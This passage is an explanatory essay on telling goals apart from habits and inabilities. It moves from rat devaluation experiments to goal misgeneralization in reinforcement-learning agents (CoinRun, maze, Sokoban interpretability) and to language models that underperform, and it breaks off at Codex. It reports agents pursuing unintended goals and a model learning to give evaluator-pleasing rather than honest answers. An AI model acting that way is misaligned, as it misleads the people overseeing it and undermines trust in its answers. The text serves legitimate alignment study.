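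Edward Tolman thought that animals act because they expect particular outcomes. In his laboratory, rats ran through a maze to a bowl of bran mash on nine trials and found less attractive sunflower seeds on the tenth. On the eleventh they ran more slowly, as if they had expected the mash and been disappointed. But Blaisdell points out that changing the reward in this way may alter the connection between stimulus and response directly, without the rats expecting anything. To rule this out, an experimenter has to change how much the rat likes the food without letting the rat work for it in the meantime.

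### Adams and Dickinson's experiments

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, did this with hungry rats:

1. The rats learned to press a lever for one food. They also received a second food that did not depend on pressing. In the first experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in the second they alternated within each session.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenters paired one of the foods with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. For the experimental group, it was the food they had worked for. For the control group, it was the free food.
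3. The rats went back to the lever, which no longer delivered anything. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the control group.

Later tests, in which the rats could earn food again, confirmed that the two groups had aversions of similar strength. Since the control rats had also been ill and come to dislike a familiar food, a general wariness of food can't explain the difference. The rats also couldn't have connected the illness with the lever, because they were somewhere else when they fell ill.

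The last stage has to run without food because a devalued pellet would weaken even a pure habit. If pressing delivers something nauseating, the nausea punishes the press, so Thorndike's account also predicts that the rat will press less. *Stimulus control of habits* reports that rats with an aversion to sucrose pellets pressed as much as healthy rats while no pellets came, but less once the pellets returned. Testing only with pellets would have wrongly suggested that the rats had been pressing to get them.

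### What the rival explanation has to assume

After its illness, the rat returns to the same lever in the same box, with no food present. Only its reaction to the food has changed. If it had learned only to press when it sees the lever, the illness should make no difference to its pressing.

Blaisdell describes an experiment by Colwill and Rescorla (1985) in which each rat learned to press a lever for one reward and pull a chain for another. The rewards were sugar solution and food pellets. After the experimenters paired one reward with illness, the rats did less of the action that had earned it, but not less of the other. Both actions took place in the same box, so the result is evidence against one possible defence of Thorndike, which is that a rat that has gone off a food finds the whole box less exciting and does less of everything.

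The defender could then say that the lever reminds the rat of sugar and the chain reminds it of pellets, and that rats are drawn to reminders of things they like. This would be *Pavlovian conditioning*, in which an animal learns that one thing signals another, regardless of what the animal does. In 1996 Dickinson and colleagues gave rats a single pole that they could push left for one food or right for another. Devaluing one food still mainly reduced pushes in the direction that had earned it, even though the same pole had been paired with both foods. To explain this, the defender has to say that something in the rat links each direction to a particular food and changes when the rat stops liking that food. That explanation already includes most of what a representation of the food was supposed to add.

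As with the robot at the door, some set of rules without a goal will fit whatever the rats do. The rats might have had a rule for pressing less after an illness that followed pellets, but neither evolution nor training had prepared them for a lever that delivers pellets and an injection that makes the pellets disgusting. If we think the rats represent the food, we can predict the result for any action that earns it, whereas an explanation by separate rules needs a new rule for each action and each food, usually added after seeing the result. This is a good reason to prefer the explanation that the rats represent the food, provided we assume rats work for what they like.

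### Two criteria for a goal-directed action

Dickinson later proposed two criteria that an action must meet to count as goal-directed, which Okasha sets out:

- The *goal criterion* requires the action to be sensitive to whether its outcome is currently a goal for the animal.
- The *instrumental criterion* requires the action to be sensitive to whether it causes the outcome.

Outcome devaluation tests whether an animal's action depends on how much it values the food. To test whether the action also depends on its causal connection to the food, an experimenter can make the food depend on a different action, or deliver it whether or not the animal acts. Carruthers, in *On Being Simple Minded*, reports that rats act less as this connection weakens. Rats also share an illusion with people: if a reward comes just as often without the action, but a signal such as a sound marks the rewards that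 come without it, both behave as if their action were causing the reward.

A stricter test of the second criterion is an *omission schedule*, in which acting cancels the reward. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) describes a pigeon that had learned to peck at a small visual signal for food. The experimenters then withheld food whenever the pigeon pecked. Without food, the signal lost its attraction and the pecking died out. Food then followed the signal again, so the pigeon resumed pecking and lost the food again. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. The pigeon could clearly leave the signal alone, and there is no reason to think it preferred to go without food. Its pecking was a Pavlovian response to a signal for food and was not guided by its consequences.

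### A third diagnosis

In 1982 Adams reported that rats pressed less after devaluation if they had earned the reward 100 times, but rats that had earned it 500 times pressed about as much as rats that still liked the food. For the rats with more training, pressing had become a *habit*, a response that the surroundings trigger whether or not the animal still wants the outcome.

Dickinson argued in 1985 that the amount of training does not itself cause habits. A well-trained rat presses at a steady rate, so it no longer experiences what happens when it presses more or less. Some reward schedules have the same effect early in training. Suppose a new pellet becomes available 60 seconds after the last one, and the next press delivers it. A rat that doubles its rate from 10 to 20 presses a minute earns at most six more pellets an hour. If every tenth press delivered a pellet instead, doubling the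 rate would raise its earnings from 60 pellets an hour to 120. The first schedule gives the rat much less evidence that pressing faster earns more food, and is more likely to produce a habit.

In 2011, Klossek and colleagues found a similar pattern in preschool children, who performed actions to watch video clips. After watching one clip until they were tired of it, children who had always been able to choose between two actions favoured the one that played the other clip. Children who had practised the actions just as often, but separately, used both equally.

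A rat that presses out of habit may still know that the food is bad. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats with an aversion to the food kept pressing at the normal rate when no food came, but they visited the food tray less often than rats without the aversion. The illness had changed how they valued the food, even though it hadn't reduced their pressing.

Such a rat presses the lever out of habit, with no goal in operation. No capability limitation explains the pressing, because the rat has the relevant knowledge and could leave the lever alone. We also do not have to suppose that it is pursuing some other goal. The habit could be called an inability to use what the rat knows, but it would serve the rat well if it still wanted the food, whereas a missing key gets in the way of any goal.

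An animal can therefore represent an outcome and still do something that the representation doesn't control. A habit also has to be corrected differently, because teaching the rat that the food is bad has no effect if it already knows. Letting it press and receive the bad food often works, although rats given a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor kept pressing at the normal rate even then.

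### When a rat keeps pressing for other reasons

A rat may keep pressing after devaluation because it hasn't discovered that it now dislikes the food, so continued pressing doesn't always show a habit. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, studied this with 16 thirsty rats. The rats had 15 sessions to learn to earn water by pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, or the reverse. They then had one 30-minute session in which the same sequence earned sugar solution.

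Eight rats received lithium chloride immediately after the sugar session. The other eight received it six hours later, too late for them to associate its effects with the sugar. The groups had worked for the sugar at similar rates, performing the first action 5.8 and 5.5 times a minute and the second 6.9 and 6.5 times. The next day, with no reward available, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less often than the others, but the first just as often.

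In a second experiment, every rat received the injection right after the sugar session. Half then tasted the sugar again, and the other half tasted only water. The rats that tasted the sugar again performed the first action less than the others did, but the groups did not differ on the second action. Balleine and colleagues conclude that the action furthest from the reward depends on what the animal has learned by tasting the reward, while the action closest to it responds more directly, through a Pavlovian process.

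A rat that has not tasted the sugar since it was devalued may keep pressing out of habit, or because it wrongly expects to enjoy the sugar, which is a capability limitation. Experimenters can check which by letting the rat taste the sugar again before the test. Overtrained rats often keep pressing even after that.

Rats switched from hunger to thirst adjust their behaviour only if they have previously consumed the rewards while thirsty. In another example from Heyes and Dickinson, an experimenter who doesn't know this makes hungry rats thirsty, expecting them to work harder for sugar solution, and concludes from their unchanged behaviour that they had no goal.

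The rat may also be pressing for something other than the food. If it had come to enjoy the click of the lever, it would keep pressing for the click however disgusting the pellets became. Devaluing the pellets can show that the rat isn't working for them, but before calling the pressing a habit, an experimenter also has to show that other goals are unlikely.

### Is the causal criterion too strict?

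Carruthers accepts that rats reason about how to get what they want, but denies that an animal has to represent causes to do so. A bird that flies to its hidden seeds combines a desire for food with a mental map. It doesn't have to think that flying in a certain direction will *cause* it to be near the seeds. Similarly, people who want a beer and remember there is one in the fridge often just walk to the kitchen.

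Carruthers makes the same argument for honeybees. A bee that has learned that nectar lies 200 metres north of the hive can use this to fly north when it wants nectar, and south when it is at the flowers and wants to go home. Because the same information serves two goals, he thinks bees have beliefs and desires. Okasha agrees that the instrumental criterion is too demanding. He suggests counting behaviour as goal-directed when it is so flexible and complex that no other kind of explanation is feasible, though he admits this is vaguer.

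Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff also argued that no single experiment can refute a claim about an animal's beliefs, because one can always revise the background assumptions. Heyes and Dickinson agree, but they want some conditions under which people would give up such a claim, since otherwise nothing would prevent anyone from attributing beliefs to sunflowers. Allen and Bekoff suggested too that an animal on an omission schedule might keep acting because it still gets the reward often enough to keep believing that its action works. Heyes and Dickinson reply that this doesn't fit the pigeon's cycles, in which the pigeon started pecking again because food came when it did *not* peck.

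The dispute over maps is harder to settle. Heyes and Dickinson ask how anyone could know that a bee's map means something to the bee, and not only to the scientist, unless it guides behaviour that makes sense given what the map represents. Evolution can make unthinking behaviour look sensible in natural surroundings, so they want tests in situations where the usual response stops working. This demand is reasonable, but it doesn't require the bee to represent causes. A bee that used the same map for a new goal in an unfamiliar situation would largely meet it. Carruthers's objection also doesn't affect the goal criterion, which matters more for deciding what an animal is trying to achieve.

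Allen (1995) warns in *Intentionality* against fixing a definition before doing the experiments. Chemists studied gold by its colour, density and hardness long before they understood atoms, and would have gone wrong if they had treated those properties as the definition. On this view, Dickinson's criteria are a good way to find clear cases of represented goals, but an animal that fails them may still represent a goal.

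### Are habits as easy to produce in people?

In 2009 Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty trained people to press buttons for snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they were tired of it. After one day of training, people pressed less for that snack. After three days of training, they did not reduce their pressing, which looked like the effect Adams had found in rats.

Other researchers have had trouble repeating this. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments, including two independent attempts to repeat the 2009 result, in which longer training did not make people less sensitive to devaluation. A joint experiment by four laboratories, published by Pool and colleagues in 2022, also found no overall effect of the amount of training. An exploratory analysis suggested that the effect might depend on stress. Less stressed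 people seemed to start acting out of habit as they practised more, while more stressed people seemed to do so already after moderate training.

People may form habits in these experiments but override them. Hardwick and colleagues (2019) had people practise pressing a particular key for each symbol, then changed some of the pairings. People with enough time pressed the new key. When they had to respond within a fraction of a second, those with long practice often pressed the old one. This suggests that people still prepared the old response when they saw the symbol, but normally replaced it before acting.

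These results count against assuming that a person who has done something thousands of times must be acting from habit. They also suggest that the diagnosis can depend on how much time someone has to think. They don't undermine the reasoning behind outcome devaluation, which has never depended on how quickly habits form.

### A robot at the wrong bay

The same method could help with a machine whose goal nobody knows. Suppose a warehouse robot that learns as it works is sent to bay 7 for a parcel ten times, and goes to bay 2 all ten times. Giving it an accurate map makes no difference. Bay 2 has a green charging pad, and the owner suspects that the robot goes there to charge.

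The owner makes 20 copies of the robot. In another building, ten copies learn that green pads drain their batteries, and ten learn that blue pads do. Once each group avoids the pads it learned about, the owner brings all the copies back and switches off the pad at bay 2, so it neither charges nor drains them.

If the copies that learned about green pads now go to bay 2 on two trips out of ten, and the others on nine, the robot was probably going there to charge, and it has a misaligned goal. If both groups still go on nine trips out of ten, charging isn't the reason. The robot may have a habit, or it may go there for something else, such as a draught that cools its motor, which the owner would have to devalue too. If both groups go on five trips out of ten, the lessons have probably just unsettled them. If the copies that avoid bay 2 still can't find bay 7, the robot also has a capability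 limitation.

The test is less informative for a robot that has stopped learning. The owner could run the test by fully charging the robot's battery before each trip. But if the robot was trained with both full and empty batteries, it may have learned a separate route for each. It would then stop going to bay 2 when its battery was full, without representing charging as a goal. The rats' behaviour was better evidence because they had never had to decide whether to press for a food that had made them ill.

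## Game-playing agents that go to the wrong place

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced failures like the warehouse robot's by training agents to play simple video games and then changing the games. These were the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. Other researchers have since repeated the experiments and looked inside one of the agents.

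### The coin at the end of the level

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. Each level has a new computer-generated layout, so an agent can't succeed by memorising moves. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play the game using reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the agent by trial and error so that it earns more reward. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

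In the test levels, the coin was in a random place that the agents could reach. The agents still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

An agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident, so its success rate can be misleading. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a *CoinRun* agent in the same way and tried it on 50,000 test levels. It got the coin in 59.13%, but a program that only moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the end wall forever while the coin lay in view behind it.

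In another level, the trained agent stayed on the left because there were monsters ahead. Armstrong and colleagues, some of whom work for Aligned AI, had also used the company's proprietary method to train an agent to pursue the coin. That agent jumped straight to the coin, which ended the level before the monsters mattered. The monsters were mainly an obstacle to reaching the end of the level, which nobody had wanted the agent to do for its own sake, but an observer who saw only the first agent would probably have blamed a lack of skill.

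Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of the levels. A share of 2% was enough to make the agents go for the coin much more reliably in the test levels. This shows that the same kind of network can learn to find coins anywhere, but it doesn't show that the original agent could find them. Langosco and colleagues write that such an agent "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere", which would be a capability limitation if its goal were to get coins.

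The informative levels may hardly affect training if they are too rare. Suppose the coin is away from the end in one level out of 1,000, and an agent that ignores it gets 0 there instead of 10. The agent's average reward is 9.99 instead of 10, so training for the highest average does little to change its behavior. Its *regret*, the gap between its reward and the best possible reward, is 10 in that level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralization can survive training that approximately maximises average reward, but not training that minimises the largest expected regret. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than the standard method, although they did not always find the policy that the theory requires.

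Langosco and colleagues found unintended goals in other games as well. An agent that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent, which had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, chose a yellow gem over a red diagonal line 89% of the time. That choice is a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things.

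In a third game, an agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it already had. In those cases it had an unintended goal and was also mistaken about how to achieve it.

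Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn substitute goals that are simpler than the intended one or that offer more frequent success, as collecting keys does. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines how to predict an agent's behaviour in new surroundings from its training. The study covers over 100 training procedures and tests each resulting agent in over 250 unfamiliar environments. According to the paper, researchers still know comparatively little about how successive stages of training shape an agent's final behaviour.

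### A wall that the agent can walk through

The CoinRun agent's behaviour fits "go to the right" and "go to the wall at the end" equally well, so Langosco and colleagues separated the two goals. Their agents had an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. During training, the critic's estimates guide changes to the actor.

The critic gave high estimates at the end of a level, with no discernible difference between levels where a coin was in view and levels where it wasn't. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

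The designers wanted the agent to get the coin, the critic's estimates favoured the wall, and the actor went right. Which of these counts as the agent's goal depends on what we include in the agent. After training, the actor alone determines the agent's moves. The critic's estimates no longer affect behaviour, so they don't qualify as an internal goal representation, defined as a state that helps to cause behaviour. If training resumed, the critic would influence the actor again, and there would be a stronger reason to count its estimates as part of the agent's goal.

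An engineer looking for this network's goal might well have examined only the critic, since it estimates value, and wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall. A readable representation of value is therefore weak evidence about a goal until someone has checked that the representation controls the agent's behaviour.

It is also unclear whether going right is a goal. The right-turning robot at the two doors had no goal, and a rule such as "press right, and jump when something is in the way" doesn't specify an outcome. To say that a policy misgeneralizes a goal, one needs a way to distinguish pursuing a goal from merely reacting.

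### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues took their method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs and compares two families of explanation for them.

A *device* is a rule that goes directly from inputs to outputs. Each device d gives the observed outputs some probability, d(y | x), and has a weight w_d that expresses how plausible it was beforehand. Together the devices form a mixture:

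M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d · d(y | x)

An *agent* is a pursuer of some goal u. It takes one of the best actions for u with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise takes one of the other actions at random. Orseau and colleagues average over all values of ε from 0 to 1, which gives the probability π_u(y | x) of the observed outputs for someone pursuing u with an unknown level of skill. The agents form a second mixture, with a weight w_u for each goal:

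M_g(y | x) = Σ w_u · π_u(y | x)

If the two families are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent:

P(agent | x, y) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

The test system moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, and each of the four possible goals is to reach a different balloon. It sees only what is in the square ahead and remembers only its last move, which gives 24 situations and about 10¹⁴ possible rules.

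Suppose a system that has just moved right moves right ten more times, along an empty corridor with the red balloon at the far end and the other balloons behind it. All ten moves are the best ones for reaching the red balloon. Averaged over ε, that goal gives the moves a probability of 1/11. The goal has a weight of 1/4, so it contributes 1/44, or about 0.023, and the other goals add almost nothing. If the system is a device, it has met the same situation ten times and responded the same way each time. The device mixture gives this a probability of 1/286, or about 0.0035. The probability that the system is an agent is then 0.023 / (0.023 + 0.0035), or about 0.87.

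Langosco and colleagues count a policy as misgeneralizing its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and the agent mixture explains its behaviour better than the device mixture. They tested this definition on four kinds of path that they generated themselves on a 20-by-20 grid. The scores below are negative log probabilities, so a lower score means a better fit.

| Path | Score as agent | Score as device | Probability of an agent |
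|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Knows one fixed path and wanders at random elsewhere | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method classifies the policy with the wrong goal as an agent and the broken policy as a device, as Langosco and colleagues had hoped.

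### What the comparison takes for granted

The verdict depends on the list of goals. If the grid had 100 balloons instead of four, with the other 99 behind the system in the corridor, the weight of the red balloon would fall from 1/4 to 1/100. The same ten moves by the same system would then give a probability of only 0.21 that it was an agent.

Whether a system counts as an agent or a device depends just as much on the list of devices. Orseau and colleagues point out that a list of every possible program would include one that plans towards goals, so any agent could also count as a device with only a limited penalty. They suggest, as one remedy, giving less weight to programs that take a long time to run. They also accept that a purely reactive system can be easiest to describe by its goal. Their example is the network that suggests moves in the Go program AlphaGo, which plays at a high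 level even without searching ahead. "It wants to win" is a much shorter description of the network than a list of its connections.

Orseau and colleagues tested a clumsy agent with a goal, which Langosco and colleagues did not include in their grid test. This system took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough. It scored 72.0 as an agent and 83.5 as a device, where lower is better, so the method still classified it as having a goal. Another system seemed to head for one balloon and then switch to another. It scored 92.1 as an agent with a single goal and 64.5 as a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals, its score as an agent improved to 30.3.

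A much clumsier agent, one that wants the cheese but can hardly steer, would be classified as a device, just like a system that wants nothing. A system that moved at random for 100 steps scored 141.6 as a device and 144.1 as an agent, giving a 0.92 probability that it was a device. But guessing each move with a probability of 1/4 would score 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which is better than either, so the device family had not explained the behaviour at all. The broken policy's score of 69 is likewise about what blind guessing would achieve over 50 steps. The label "device" can therefore mean that a simple rule fits well, as with a system that turns at every wall, or only that no goal fits.

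Like most methods of inverse reinforcement learning, this one assumes that agents make mistakes only at random, so it would class the muddled delivery robot as a device or as an agent pursuing some other goal. The method has similar trouble with false beliefs. If a mouse wants cheese but is wrong about where the cheese is, it takes an efficient path to the wrong square. It then earns little reward and looks very much like an agent, so its behavior counts as goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition.

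Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to choose useful weights for possible goals, and that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a measure that is easier to compute. It is the ratio of two probabilities: that of getting a policy by picking a reward function at random and finding a nearly optimal policy for it, and that of getting the same policy by picking one at random. A classifier can learn to estimate this ratio. But the result depends on how the reward functions are picked, so this measure also requires a choice of weights for possible goals. For example, picking reward functions that reward only a few states favours policies that look far ahead.

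If a policy is simple enough to read, there is less need to estimate. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. In training, the agent always had to reach the same square while avoiding lava that never moved. It succeeded, but reading the tree showed that the rules suited only that layout and did not extend to the overall goal of avoiding lava and reaching a given square.

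### A misleading partner and a flipped view

A rival definition makes ability part of the test. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, say that a system's goal has misgeneralized in a new setting if two things are true:

- The system is capable of the intended goal there. They provisionally take this to mean that someone could quickly tune it to do the task, compared with training a new system from scratch.
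- Its behaviour does not fit the intended goal but does fit another one, in the sense that it performs the other task well without any tuning.

"Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals" states that a system can show goal misgeneralization without an internal representation of a goal, a desire to pursue it, or training by reinforcement learning. One of the paper's cases is a language model that had seen ten examples in which it asked a user for the values of two unknowns and then worked out a sum. When it had to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked, "What's 6?"

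Shah and colleagues' main example is an agent in a three-dimensional world that has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know. It gains reward for each correct sphere and loses reward for each wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it and to remember the order after it left. The researchers then gave the agent a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following this partner and losing reward, although it could observe the penalties, and did far worse than a policy that moves at random.

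When Shah and colleagues instead turned the same agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. They call this a failure of capability, because the agent no longer did anything coherent. This failure was also much less harmful, since an agent that stands still collects few penalties.

The difference in harm is clear, but the diagnosis of the first failure is less certain. To succeed with a misleading partner, the agent would have to stop following after a penalty and find the order by exploring. Shah and colleagues list its capabilities as moving through the environment and imitating another agent, and neither includes working out an order from penalties. Brief extra training with misleading partners would help settle this. If the agent learned to explore much faster than a new agent would, it was capable of the intended goal, but if it took as long, it had a capability limitation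 by Shah and colleagues' own standard.

The agent's network was the same in the flipped-view test, so it would be odd if turning the picture upside down had removed its goal. Perhaps it was still trying to follow its partner, but its movements no longer matched what it saw. Shah and colleagues can accept that the flip removed the goal, because they define goals relative to a setting. They also want the other goal to be a non-trivial task, which excludes "stay near the top of the map".

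The condition about capability improves on Langosco and colleagues' definition, which could count an agent as misgeneralizing even if it was incapable of achieving the intended goal. But the condition doesn't distinguish false beliefs from wrong goals. The misinformed delivery robot fetched parcel B efficiently, and it would have fetched A if someone had corrected its record. If correcting a record counts as quick tuning, the robot meets both conditions, even though its goal was A all along.

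### When several goals fit

Behaviour usually fits more than one goal, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. They trained an agent to collect apples in a grid with monsters, where shields give protection. It trained in games of 25 steps, where monsters were almost always present, and then played games of 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples, though it still collected some apples. Its behaviour fell between "collect shields only when there are monsters" and "always prefer shields".

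Very different goals can fit the same past choices. Suppose Alice uses a flight-booking assistant. She dislikes high prices, stops and night flights, and scores a flight as −1 × cost − 5 × stops − 3 if it is at night. The assistant looks for any scoring rule that reproduces her past choices, and happens to find +1 × cost − 5 × stops + 2 if the flight is at night. The first three flights below come from Shah and colleagues' example, and the last two are another choice Alice might face.

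| Flight | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|
| Past choice: cost 7, non-stop, night | −10 | 9 |
| Past choice: cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Past choice: cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| New choice: cost 4, non-stop, day | −4 | 4 |
| New choice: cost 8, non-stop, night | −11 | 10 |

Both rules pick the first of the three past flights. In the new choice, Alice wants the cheap daytime flight, but the assistant books the expensive night one. It could easily book the right flight if someone changed just three numbers. This is therefore goal misgeneralization by Shah and colleagues' definition.

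Countless other rules also fit the assistant's bookings, but anyone can look up the one it uses in its list of numbers. For a system without such a list, Shah and colleagues' definition gives a set of goals but no way to choose among them.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalizes the problem for systems trained to answer questions honestly. Its definition of goal misgeneralization also requires the agent to remain robustly capable, so that its failure is "not just a capability failure". If an evaluator who can make mistakes rewards the answers, the agent may learn to give answers the evaluator would approve instead of honest ones. This can happen even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, because the two goals then lead to the same answers.

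### Inside the maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese. In its training mazes, the cheese was always in the top-right five-by-five area.

Mini and colleagues first studied the network's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the corner divide. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. They could predict whether it would with 82.4% accuracy, using three distances in each maze. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even for paths of equal length, as if seeing cheese nearby attracted the network. They conclude that it pursues several goals, depending on the circumstances. One could also describe it as having a single goal that gives some value to both cheese and corner, and these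 statistics fit either description.

About halfway through the network, they examined 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. In 11 channels, the high numbers followed the cheese wherever it was. Two experiments tested whether these channels affected behaviour:

- Mini and colleagues replaced the activity of the 11 channels with activity from another maze. If the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the network's preferred move at the dividing point changed in 40% of cases. If it was in the same place, the move changed in 11%.
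- They set a single number in one channel, out of 32,768 numbers at that stage, to a high value. The network then often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

This control was only partial. It was harder to steer the network to places far from the route to the top right corner. Moving the real cheese also worked better than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

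The result helps answer a question CoinRun left open, whether an agent that goes to the wrong place can recognize the object it was trained to reach. The maze network registers cheese outside the area where the cheese always appeared in training, but sometimes goes to the corner anyway. An inability to see the cheese is therefore a poor general explanation of the network's failures.

Mini and colleagues describe the 11 channels as representations of a goal. The channels represent the cheese's location and help cause movement towards it, so they fit the definition of an internal goal representation fairly well. But they fit the description of a world model just as well. When an experimenter edits a channel, the network may acquire a new destination, or it may still have the goal of reaching the cheese but now have a false belief about where the cheese is. The owner of the delivery robot could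 redirect it in the same way by altering its record of the parcels.

Another of their experiments supports the second reading. They subtracted the network's activity in a maze with cheese from its activity in the same maze without cheese, to isolate what the cheese contributed.

Adding this difference to the network's activity made it much less likely to go for the cheese, and it often behaved as if it had not perceived any. Subtracting the difference did not make it more likely to go for the cheese. A similar edit made the network more likely to go to the top right corner, but the reverse edit did not make it less likely. Mini and colleagues did not find a part of the network that they could adjust in both directions to make either behavior more or less likely.

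### Plans inside Sokoban agents

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a level impossible to solve. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a network for such games that runs several rounds of computation before each move. It has no built-in planner or model of the game, but it behaves as if it plans. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines whether it actually does.

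The researchers trained probes to predict, from the network's activity at each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network revised some that led nowhere.

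To test whether these plans guided behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They edited the network's activity so that it represented the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned. The agent then took the long route in 90–99% of attempts, depending on which layer they edited, and pushed a box along the long route in 56–81%. Edits based on untrained probes succeeded in at most 34%.

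In every successful case the agent still solved the level, so the edits changed its plan but not its goal. This makes it possible to tell a bad plan from a wrong goal even in an agent that wasn't built with separate parts. Behavioural evidence also suggests that some of its failures are inabilities. Agents of this kind solve more levels when they have to wait before their first move, which gives them more time to compute. Extra time would help an agent pursue almost any goal, and here it helps them achieve the intended one.

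Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a similar network. They found 59 channels that hold the planned routes. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for 37 other channels. The network's connections extend each route square by square. Obstacles produce negative activity, which travels back along a route and removes it. Where two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the other.

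Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to repair an inability directly. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. They made its route-extending connections 1.4 times as strong, which kept longer routes stable and let it solve a 40-by-40 level. They didn't have to change its goal.

They also argue that the network is a *mesa-optimizer*, which they define as an AI that learns to pursue goals through internal reasoning, and that its learned values differ from the reward it trained on. In training, the network lost 0.1 points for every step, so a long route earned less than a short one. But the activity that represents a route does not weaken as the route gets longer. The network usually takes the shorter route only because that route is the first to connect a box to a target. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network take the longer of two routes.

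The evidence for internal planning is strong, but the evidence for a separate goal is weaker. Some channels mark the targets, and routes grow from them, so the network represents where the boxes should go. But the result of moving such a mark could be read in the same two ways as the result of moving the cheese. A clearer test would be to make the same planner bring boxes to something other than a target. The network has no separate state for its preference for short routes, which is a by-product of how fast routes grow, much as the fixed cut-out's temperature was a by-product of how its strip bent. If the agent took a long route, the routes' activity would not show whether it had misjudged the length or had no preference for a shorter one.

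*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents designed with one part that proposes targets and another that estimates whether the agent can reach them. If the estimator wrongly rates an impossible target as reachable, the agent may pursue it. Better estimates make the agent more competent at reaching its targets and less likely to choose a bad one. An engineer who improved the estimator and then saw the agent choose better targets could not conclude that its goal had been wrong, because the change only corrected the agent's estimates of what it could reach.

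## Language models that do less than they can

The Sokoban agents solved more levels when they had extra time to compute, which suggests that some of their failures came from inability. People can run more experiments of this kind on language models, because they can also reword a request or give the model a little extra training. If either change produces a better answer, the model could probably have given that answer before, so its earlier failure probably had a cause other than inability.

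### Codex and the buggy examples

In 2021 OpenAI introduced Codex, a language model that completes computer programs. If a programmer's existing code contained bugs, Codex tended to add more of them. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, asked whether this was an alignment problem. Researchers often call a model aligned if it intends to do what the user wants, but it was unclear whether Codex intended anything. They therefore proposed a test that doesn't mention intentions. A model is misaligned if it gives answer B when the user would prefer answer A, and it is capable of two things:

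- giving answer A
- telling situations in which the user wants A from situations in which the user wants B.

The first condition resembles Leike's requirement that a system counts as misaligned only if it could have done the task. The second excludes models that cannot know what the user wants.

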